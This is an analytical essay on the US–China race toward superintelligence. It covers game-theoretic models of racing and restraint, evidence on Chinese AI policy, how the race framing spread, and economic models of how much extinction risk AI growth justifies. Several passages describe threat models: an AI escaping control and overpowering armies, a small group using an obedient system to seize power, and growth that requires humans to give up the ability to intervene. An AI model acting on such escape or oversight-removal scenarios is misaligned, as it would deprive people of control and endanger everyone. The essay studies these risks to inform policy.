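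The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China", in a passage that Roussel and colleagues quote. It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

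Wu's plans are a good reason for the US not to stop alone, but a much weaker reason to reject a joint pause, because they only show what a Chinese company does when its government has not told it to stop. Beijing has overruled Alibaba before, at great cost to the company's shareholders.

Wilkinson and colleagues argue in their Chatham House paper that neither Washington nor Beijing can currently accept binding terms. Washington can already regulate many of the largest AI companies at home, so it has no incentive to limit them by treaty. Beijing cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights (a trained model's parameters) and training processes.

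The reason given for Washington seems incomplete. The main thing the US could gain from a treaty is Chinese restraint, and an American law cannot slow down a Chinese laboratory, even if it makes American systems safer. The reason is sufficient only if Washington also thinks that Beijing would cheat or that the US will win without a deal. China's refusal of inspections is the bigger obstacle, since an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the model. American companies would presumably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors.

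### How rivals trade safety for speed

The argument so far explains why neither state stops. A race could also make the competitors less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a mathematical model of how this happens.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, with every value equally likely.
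- It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works.

The variable *e* measures a team's enmity, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

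Take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, and suppose that all of them choose the same safety level. One team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous for nothing, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting until the gain and the cost are equal, which gives

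*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if the result is above 1. More enmity lowers *s* because a rival's victory hurts more. More teams lower it because each is less likely to win anyway, and so has less to lose by being careless. A higher *μ* raises *s*, since skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

The calculation changes if everyone knows everyone's capability, because the leader then only has to worry about the runner-up. If the leader has safety level *s* and is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by reducing its own safety below *s* − Δ. It has no reason to do so if it does at least as well by letting the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, where *e* is the level of enmity. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore Δ/*e*. With full enmity, the leader's AI has an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the lead is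 0.2, and is completely safe if the lead is 1 or more.

Setting *μ* at 2 in the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger rises when teams know how they compare with their rivals. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners than a team that lacks this information and has to act as if it were average.

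But teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own if skill matters little and enmity is low. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks under those conditions and a weak team rarely beats four others.

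The model's results partly support Aschenbrenner, who says the worst case is a tight race. He wants the US to have a lead of two years rather than two months, so that it could spend perhaps six months on safety. But capability in the model depends on luck, so no team can extend its lead by trying harder or alarm its rivals into doing the same. The teams also cannot agree to stop, and Armstrong and his co-authors assume that coming first is worth a great deal. They show how teams already in a race become careless, but not whether a state should enter one.

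### When racing is the rational choice

In their RAND study, Abraham and colleagues model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence. The country that develops it first receives *A*, and the other receives *B* from adopting the technology later. If both go at the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers. Both governments know and agree on all these values.

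If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it brings on the cost *c*. Accelerating therefore pays when

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If the rival accelerates, both countries bear *c* anyway. Holding back would only reduce a country's chance of winning, so it should accelerate too, however large *c* is. When the inequality holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint is also stable, but it depends on each country trusting the other to hold back.

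Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. The left-hand side is then 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is 20, both countries race and expect 40 each, although they could have had 60 each at the baseline pace. If *c* is 30, they have no reason to race unless they expect the other to. But if the loser will have to live permanently under its enemy's rule, and we set *B* at −100 to reflect that, racing is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 60. Abraham and colleagues assume that *B* is positive, but the condition depends only on the gap between *A* and *B*. The example shows how heavily Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the fear of coming second.

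The model by Abraham and colleagues treats one reckless country as being as dangerous as two, which may make racing look better than it is. If two are more dangerous than one, a state gains some safety by holding back even when its rival does not. Abraham and colleagues mention this as a possible extension. They also note that a latecomer might benefit from the leader's work, which would reduce the advantage of coming first.

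AI development involves many decisions over several years, so they also studied a version with repeated rounds. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody develops artificial general intelligence, and the countries then collect a smaller return on the progress they have made. Each gets *C* if both are careful, while a country that accelerates alone gets *F*. If the countries have to stick to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

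((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*.

With *B* and *c* both at 20 again, the term in square brackets is 4. If *p* is 0.9, careful development has to earn only about 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn 4 more. So when racing is already tempting, restraint gets harder as the breakthrough comes closer, which is also when people are likely to be most worried about the danger. And if accelerating earns more in the meantime, as investors in AI companies seem to expect, restraint fails at any value of *p*.

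Countries that can change pace can each promise to be careful until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate for good. This threat can sustain restraint if the breakthrough is probably far off and each country does better per round when both are careful than when both race. But it deters only cheating that the other side can detect, so the problem of inspections remains. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate along the way and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

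Abraham and colleagues identify what would have to be true for racing to be rational. They do not estimate *A*, *B*, *c* or *x*, so their analysis does not establish whether those conditions hold.

### An advantage that nobody has demonstrated

The case for racing depends above all on a very large gap between first and second place, which its supporters mostly assume. Aschenbrenner's evidence is a comparison with the Gulf War and a list of weapons that do not exist yet. In the Gulf War, the side with the technological lead had already built its equipment and trained people to use it, and its opponent had no nuclear weapons. A state with a lead in AI research would first have to turn that lead into equipment.

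James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, doubts that the state leading in AI could neutralise its rival's nuclear forces. In Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that the rival could defeat such attempts with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Brilliant ideas also have to get through procurement and production. Other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

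Aschenbrenner can't easily dismiss espionage, because his case that China is a competitor relies on it. He calls it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories and thinks someone could explain the essential algorithms in a one-hour call. If he is right, an American lead won't last unless companies become far better at keeping secrets, which is why he wants to lock down the laboratories. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, cites commercial deals and looser export controls as departures from the security response he expected. Soviet spies helped end an earlier American lead, the monopoly on the atomic bomb, after four years.

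He replies that the advantage does not have to be godlike. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles will slow progress. But he argues that the coalition's technology in 1991 was simply better than Iraq's, not unfathomable to the Iraqis, and that a billion superintelligent scientists would get a lot done in a few years. He also expects robots to build the factories needed for production.

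Supporters can also reasonably say that a government cannot wait for proof, since by then it might already have lost. But a government that would race because of an unproven chance of permanent subjugation has no good grounds for ignoring an unproven chance of losing control of AI. In the example where *A* is 100, *B* is −100 and *x* is 0.2, suppose there is only a one-in-four chance that the gap will be that large, and otherwise there is no gap at all. Racing is then worthwhile only if its downside, *c*, is below 15, instead of 60. Even a small chance of human extinction could push *c* above 15.

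Belief in a decisive advantage affects what officials do, whether or not the belief is correct. In a series of RAND exercises, participants had to advise the US government on how to respond to the development of artificial general intelligence. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought this technology gave the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that an unfounded fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

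A state that fears second place could also try to make second place less dangerous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the US to make its AI systems and industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than concentrate on winning or restrict progress. This would raise *B* in the RAND model, which would weaken the reason to race without requiring any promise from Beijing. It would work only if a state without superintelligence could defend itself against one that had it, and Aschenbrenner thinks it could not.

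## The case that rival states share an interest in restraint

If superintelligence could defeat any army, it could also defeat the army of the country that built it. A state that won the race and then lost control of its system would be no better off than the loser, so both might have gained by waiting. On this view, the interests of the US and China are compatible. Each would accept restraint if it could count on the other to do the same, and rivals have sometimes built such trust.

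Three papers argue in different ways that rival states share an interest in restraint. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman, accepts what supporters of racing believe about superintelligence but argues that racing is still a mistake. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), also questions whether the winner would gain as much as supporters think. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later joined the political scientist Matthew Rendall in an October 2026 paper that warns the US government it may be about to start a race that does not yet exist.

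### A weapon that threatens its owner

Katzke and Futerman grant that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. A state that raced under those conditions would have to overcome three dangers to benefit from winning.

It would first have to avoid a war. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to disable its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. It could do so with hackers or conventional weapons, aiming at data centres and chip factories and hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the US to escape this risk, and none of them helps the case for racing:

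- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it isn't racing, and the US has no reason to race either.
- The US might hide its project. But electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give away anything so large.
- China might hold off because it expected to win. But then the race would be so close that the US would have no time to spare for safety.

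Better security would not solve the problem, because China will keep up if it can steal American research and has more reason to attack if it can't. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) points out that the nuclear arms race also brought the US closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban missile crisis, John F. Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even.

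The state would then have to keep control of the system it had built. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how hard this is, but they argue that a decisive advantage would make failure both worse and more likely. It would be worse because the escaped system could overpower every army. It would be more likely because engineers would have little time to find out whether methods that controlled weaker systems still worked. Only a sudden leap could produce such an advantage, since slow progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere.

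The last danger is that an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use it to stage a coup. A race would also require speed and secrecy, so the public would have little say.

This last point gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it gives their leaders a weaker one, because they might expect to be in charge. China's leaders already rule without competitive elections, so they presumably have less to lose from further concentration of power, unless they fear that somebody else would control the system.

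Katzke and Futerman represent the overall situation by giving each state a payoff of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. This is a trust dilemma in which restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will hold back too. The numbers are illustrative, though, and the low threshold depends mostly on the 10 assigned to mutual restraint.

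Katzke and Futerman's reasoning is strongest if superintelligence arrives suddenly and is overwhelmingly powerful. If AI improves gradually, they expect other states to keep up, so racing would give no state a decisive advantage. But an intermediate lead might bring large profits, better intelligence and an edge in conventional war without frightening a rival into attacking. They reply that a state can seek a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence, and that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The second claim is doubtful while companies sell versions of their most capable models to the public.

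### From a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the numerical payoffs to each state that a supporter of racing might give, then change them one at a time. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters, not their size.

| Step | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
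| 2. A race is more dangerous than they think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 3. Winning may bring less than they think | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| 4. Cooperation brings benefits of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Trust dilemma |

They lower the value of mutual racing in step 2 because AI could cause a catastrophe in several largely independent ways. An AI system could escape control. A small group could use an obedient system to seize power, or fear of falling behind could start a war. Smaller shocks could add up to a collapse, and people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they no longer governed themselves. Making AI do what its developers intend would solve only the first problem. The others need laws, treaties and new institutions, which a race would leave little time to create.

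Supporters of racing often argue that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, so slower AI development would mean slower safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of looking for dangerous behaviour, and finding it is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

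In step 3 they reduce the value of racing while the rival holds back, because a small lead may not be decisive and the rival can steal models or sabotage data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is only barely true. If its rival holds back, a state now gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, it gets 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. A state with any doubt about its rival would therefore race.

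The conclusion therefore depends on step 4. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give mutual restraint a higher value because states that cooperate could do safety research together, agree on standards and reduce the risk of war. They think deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's superintelligence project, might also help, but they are unsure whether it is wise. If hackers could not break into a well-defended project, only a missile strike could stop it. They also leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is, which is a large gap because the final result depends on it.

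They could have reached a trust dilemma without this bonus. A state that races alone can also lose control of its AI or provoke an attack, yet they subtract nothing from its payoff for these dangers. If they subtracted one point, racing alone would be worth 2 after step 3, less than the 3 for mutual restraint. Whether that deduction would be fair depends on how careful a state is when no rival is racing against it.

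### Being overtaken, provoking a war and losing control

Rendall and colleagues rely less on game theory. They argue that the US could lose a race in three ways, the simplest being that China wins. At most one country can come first, and a US attempt to race could push China to try harder than it otherwise would.

The US could also end up in a war that nobody planned. AI capability is hard to measure, so each side might enter a confrontation believing it was stronger. Faster weapons would leave less time for decisions, and a state falling behind might let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union set a precedent with its "dead hand" system. A race would also increase tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

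Rendall and colleagues think a deliberate attack to stop a rival's project is less likely than Katzke and Futerman do. Leaders are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them bombing a nuclear-armed country over computers that appear harmless. They might if a rival's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. Katzke and Futerman's warning about war assumes that leaders understand superintelligence. Leaders who don't are less likely to attack, but also less likely to slow down for fear of losing control.

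Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the worst risk. The least careful developer could cause a catastrophe for everyone. A 2020 survey they cite found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and people who dismissed safety concerns ran several of them. A deal between Washington and Beijing would not necessarily bind developers in other countries. In the long run, Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any restriction harder to maintain.

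They are also sceptical of Aschenbrenner's plan to win a lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Even if China did not attack while it fell behind, the US government would have to want to use its lead this way, and they say the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

The most practical suggestion is that the US should give away methods for keeping AI under control. No state benefits when its rival loses control of its AI, so even a selfish government has a reason to share them. During the Cold War, the US told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing requires no treaty or inspectors, although some of the methods could also make Chinese AI systems more capable.

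### Whether China is racing

Published Chinese policy shows little sign of a race to superintelligence. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence. Its goal is to spread AI across many industries to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does mention general artificial intelligence, but commits the country only to "explore development paths" for it. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project.

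Some Chinese companies are more ambitious, but their ambitions do not make superintelligence a goal of the Chinese state. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu AI say they want to build artificial general intelligence. These companies have far fewer resources than their American counterparts. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

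Chinese models have also improved quickly, despite a shortage of advanced chips. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump returned to office in January 2025, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, said the model showed that the race was very competitive. Fast progress is weak evidence of Beijing's aims, because a government that wants AI in factories and hospitals also wants better models. But it means China could join a race sooner if its aims changed.

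China's restraint may not be entirely voluntary. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that staking everything on computing power would make no sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less money than their American competitors. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, similarly thinks China lacked computing power rather than interest. If they are right, a larger supply of chips could change Chinese strategy. There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese government was not racing to superintelligence in early 2026, but much weaker evidence that it would not want to. A secret programme is also possible, though Beijing would have as much trouble hiding a very large one as Washington would.

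The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were in a race either. Rendall and colleagues note that it has repeatedly loosened export controls, for example by letting Nvidia send its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would be unlikely to do this if it believed a few months' lead would decide the future. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also pointed to low government spending on frontier systems, researchers who still moved between countries, and companies that published their models for anyone to download.

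The absence of a race between governments is only partly reassuring. American companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence, and if one succeeded, officials in Beijing might not care that the project was private.

### How the idea of a race spread

American fears of an AI race grew out of a real Chinese document, the State Council's 2017 plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In *When the chips are down* (April 2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors argue that technology companies then helped make the idea persuasive. One of the co-authors wrote the Transformer article, which draws on their research and gives many examples:

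- In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.
- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told senators that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data.
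- In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, paid for a website against a Californian bill that would have required safety tests. The website claimed the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In 2025 OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for the AI Action Plan. They mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright limits on AI training.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms". That seems right, but the framing could benefit these companies and still be accurate. Companies also used it to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wanted tighter export controls, while Nvidia said America would win by selling its technology to the world.

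Companies were not the only ones spreading the idea of a race. Transformer traces the Biden administration's chip controls partly to researchers and officials who feared that the first country with artificial general intelligence would dominate the rest. Some of the institutions involved received money from Open Philanthropy, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The examples strongly support the claim that companies promoted the idea, but they offer less support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's stronger claim, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that it was constructed almost entirely by "US-associated actors".

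Describing AI development as a race can help bring one about. At an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained about the first line of the American AI Action Plan, which states that the US is racing for global dominance. The participant said this line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

### Why states might race anyway

A common interest influences policy only if leaders recognise it, and some may think the risk of losing control is near zero. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions of the danger are changing. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. In a later poll, 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. But public opinion is a poor guide to what Trump or Xi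 Jinping believes. Someone who expects AI to overpower nuclear states ought to consider that it might not obey, but can still believe without contradiction that it will.

Other leaders might take the danger seriously and still accept it. Katzke and Futerman themselves give the example of a US that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the US considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Rendall and colleagues quote a similar warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control, much as some people during the Cold War said they would rather be "dead than Red".

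The example leaves out other dangers of racing. If building superintelligence also carried a 12 per cent chance of provoking an equally bad war, the US would have only a 79 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.88) of avoiding both disasters, and holding back would be slightly better. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to below 10 per cent would also make restraint the better choice. The US would be more cautious, too, if it considered extinction worse than foreign rule. Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Katzke and Futerman do not expect governments to think this way, and their case for cooperation does not require it.

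Even governments that both want to stop have to decide who stops first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic because a state's conduct affects its rival's. Their position is reasonable for a government planning years ahead, but it is little help to one that has just discovered a rival's secret programme.

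If fear is the only obstacle, each state can promise to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman suggest making these promises in public, so that breaking them would damage a government's reputation, though they admit this is a fairly weak commitment. Better ways of checking compliance would make the promises more believable.

Promises are less useful in a situation that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leading state is likely to win and fears a catastrophe, so it prefers to pause. The trailing state sees a chance to overtake and keeps going. It isn't worried that its rival will cheat, so reassurance won't change its mind. It would stop only if it feared a catastrophe more or got something in return.

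The US is ahead of China in advanced AI. If both stopped developing it on the same day, China would remain behind. If the US stopped first, China could catch up, which Washington would be reluctant to allow. The two governments could therefore agree completely about the danger of losing control of AI and still have to bargain over the US lead.

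## The case that AI's benefits are too large to delay

Some people would oppose a slowdown even if every government and company agreed to it. If advanced AI can cure diseases, raise incomes and speed up science, each year without it means more deaths and lower welfare. In both of the games at the start, mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. On this view, those two values should be swapped. Governments that failed to agree on a slowdown would then have avoided a mistake, and there would be no collective action problem to solve.

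Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm paid for the website against California's safety bill, wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lists him and the economist Tyler Cowen among those who argue that if one developer slows down, a rival will press ahead. This separate argument loses its force if the rival agrees to stop too, but the argument from benefits gets stronger because nobody would then produce the benefits.

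The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for his warnings about human extinction, has developed the argument from benefits in the most detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive will die within decades. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The comparison is fair within limits, but whether to operate depends on the risk of the surgery and how much the patient could gain. Economists have tried to estimate both.

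### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should run an AI system that makes the economy grow at a rate *g* but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone each year it runs. After *T* years, consumption per person has risen from *c*₀ to *c*₀*e*^(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is *e*^(−*δT*). To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, and that humanity, if it survives, enjoys the higher consumption forever.

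The answer depends on how much people value extra consumption. Jones uses a standard utility function,

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*)/(1 − *γ*),

or *ū* + log *c* if *γ* is 1. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant *ū* makes being alive better than that. The number *γ* measures risk aversion. The higher it is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is above 1, utility can never exceed *ū*, however rich people become. If *γ* is 1 or less, it has no upper limit.

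People should keep the AI running as long as

*v*(*c*) ≤ *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the US at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for further wealth. At some point they should switch the AI off.

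If growth is 10 per cent a year and the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, then *g*/*δ* is 10, and people should run the AI until *v* has risen from 6 to 10.

- If *γ* is 1, *v* rises only with the logarithm of consumption, which therefore has to go up by 4. Consumption becomes *e*⁴, or about 55, times as large. This takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33 per cent.
- If *γ* is 2, *v* equals 7*c* − 1, with today's consumption counted as 1. It reaches 10 when *c* is 11/7, or about 1.57. This takes only 4.5 years, and the chance of extinction is 4 per cent.

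If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, *g*/*δ* is 5. That is already below 6, so with *γ* at 1 the best choice changes from using the AI for forty years to never switching it on. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody knows enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

The formula also implies that countries could disagree because some are richer than others, even without any rivalry between them. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the US average has a *v* of 2.5 and should accept a risk of up to 4 per cent a year in return for 10 per cent growth. The limit is 1.7 per cent for the average American and 0.8 per cent for someone who consumes twice as much. A poor country could therefore want faster AI development than a rich one even if they agreed exactly about the danger. But it would also have to expect the growth to reach its own people, which is far from certain when a few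 foreign companies own the technology.

### Longer lives count for more than wealth

Jones's second model has a single decision, to adopt AI or never to do so. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Adopting AI kills everyone immediately with probability *δ*. If it does not, growth speeds up, and mortality may also fall by half, so that people live to 200 on average. These are the highest values of *δ* at which adopting AI is worthwhile:

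| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1.01** | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| **2** | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| **3** | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With *γ* at 2, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above 7.1 per cent, because people who already live comfortably gain little from becoming vastly richer. Extra years of life do not lose their value in this way in the model. An AI catastrophe would also take away years of life, so Jones can compare the years gained directly with the years lost.

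The table does not settle how much growth to expect. At one extreme, the economist Daron Acemoglu has estimated that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 per cent in total over ten years. At the other, Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year possible once machines can do every job, including research and management. Human labour would then no longer limit production, and output could grow as fast as people or machines added computers and robots, although energy shortages and other physical limits could prevent this. Growiec and Prettner also wrote in April 2026 that AI's transformative effects on the economy were yet to come, so the historical record does not yet rule out either view.

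Jones's formula shows how much the disagreement matters. With *γ* at 2 and his other values, welfare is proportional to

7/(0.01 + *m*) − 1/(0.01 + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is the yearly death rate. Without AI this comes to 350 − 25, or 325. With 10 per cent growth and unchanged lifespans it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − *δ*) × 341.7 is more than 325, which means that *δ* has to be below 4.9 per cent. Putting in other growth rates gives these limits:

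| Yearly growth with AI | Highest acceptable risk, same lifespans | Highest acceptable risk, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| **2.1%** | 0.2% | 26% |
| **5%** | 3.2% | 28% |
| **10%** | 4.9% | 29% |
| **30%** | 6.3% | 30% |

The first row overstates the gains Acemoglu estimates, because it assumes that an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth continues forever. If AI does not lengthen lives, almost any risk of extinction is too high on his estimate, and the highest acceptable risk is only about 6 per cent even if growth is explosive. Doubling lifespans raises the acceptable risk by more than 20 percentage points at every growth rate.

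The case for speed rests mainly on medicine. According to Growiec and Prettner, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned chances of catastrophe of about 10 to 25 per cent. In Jones's model, with *γ* at 2, no amount of wealth would justify such a risk, but a doubling of lifespans would. An executive who believes in both the danger and the cures can therefore keep developing AI without contradicting himself. But Jones only assumes the doubling to see what would follow from it, and he has no evidence that AI would achieve it.

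Anyone who expects very large benefits from AI also has reason to expect serious danger. Jones observes that AI is most likely to threaten humanity in the same circumstances in which it could greatly raise living standards. Growiec and Prettner go further and argue that explosive growth requires AI to make the important decisions, because waiting for human approval would slow growth. If they are right, people could have 30 per cent growth only by giving up the ability to intervene, and would have to hope that the AI's goals were good and stayed that way.

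### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept, using a similar utility function but leaving longer lives out of the main calculation. The alternative to AI is growth of 1.75 per cent a year. With future welfare discounted at 3 per cent a year, the planner would accept these chances of immediate extinction:

| Risk aversion | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
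|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8.7% | 20% | 45% |
| **1.5** | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.28% |
| **2** | 0.0005% | 0.0009% | 0.0012% |

They prefer the middle row because most studies of individual behaviour find a risk aversion above 1. In their baseline of 30 per cent growth, the planner would therefore reject even a 0.3 per cent risk. They also consider an AI that is certain to end humanity later, for example because its goals drift. The planner would accept this AI only if the end was at least 196 years away.

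A small difference in risk aversion can't explain the gap between 0.28 per cent and Jones's results. Much of the gap comes from the value that each model gives to a year of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of a subsistence minimum, and one can reproduce their results by setting today's consumption at 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean that someone who now spends $47,000 a year could survive on $1 a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this setting also makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. With Jones's value and everything else unchanged, the planner would accept a risk of about 16 per cent instead of 0.28 per cent.

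The figure of 0.28 per cent is therefore a poor guide to policy. The broader finding still holds, since both models allow much less risk when utility has an upper limit. But any single acceptable level of risk taken from this literature depends mostly on an assumption about the value of life.

### When to have the operation

Bostrom leaves consumption aside and counts years of life. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence could give them the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which would mean about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, a launch with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

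(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or whenever *x* is below 97 per cent. If it added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

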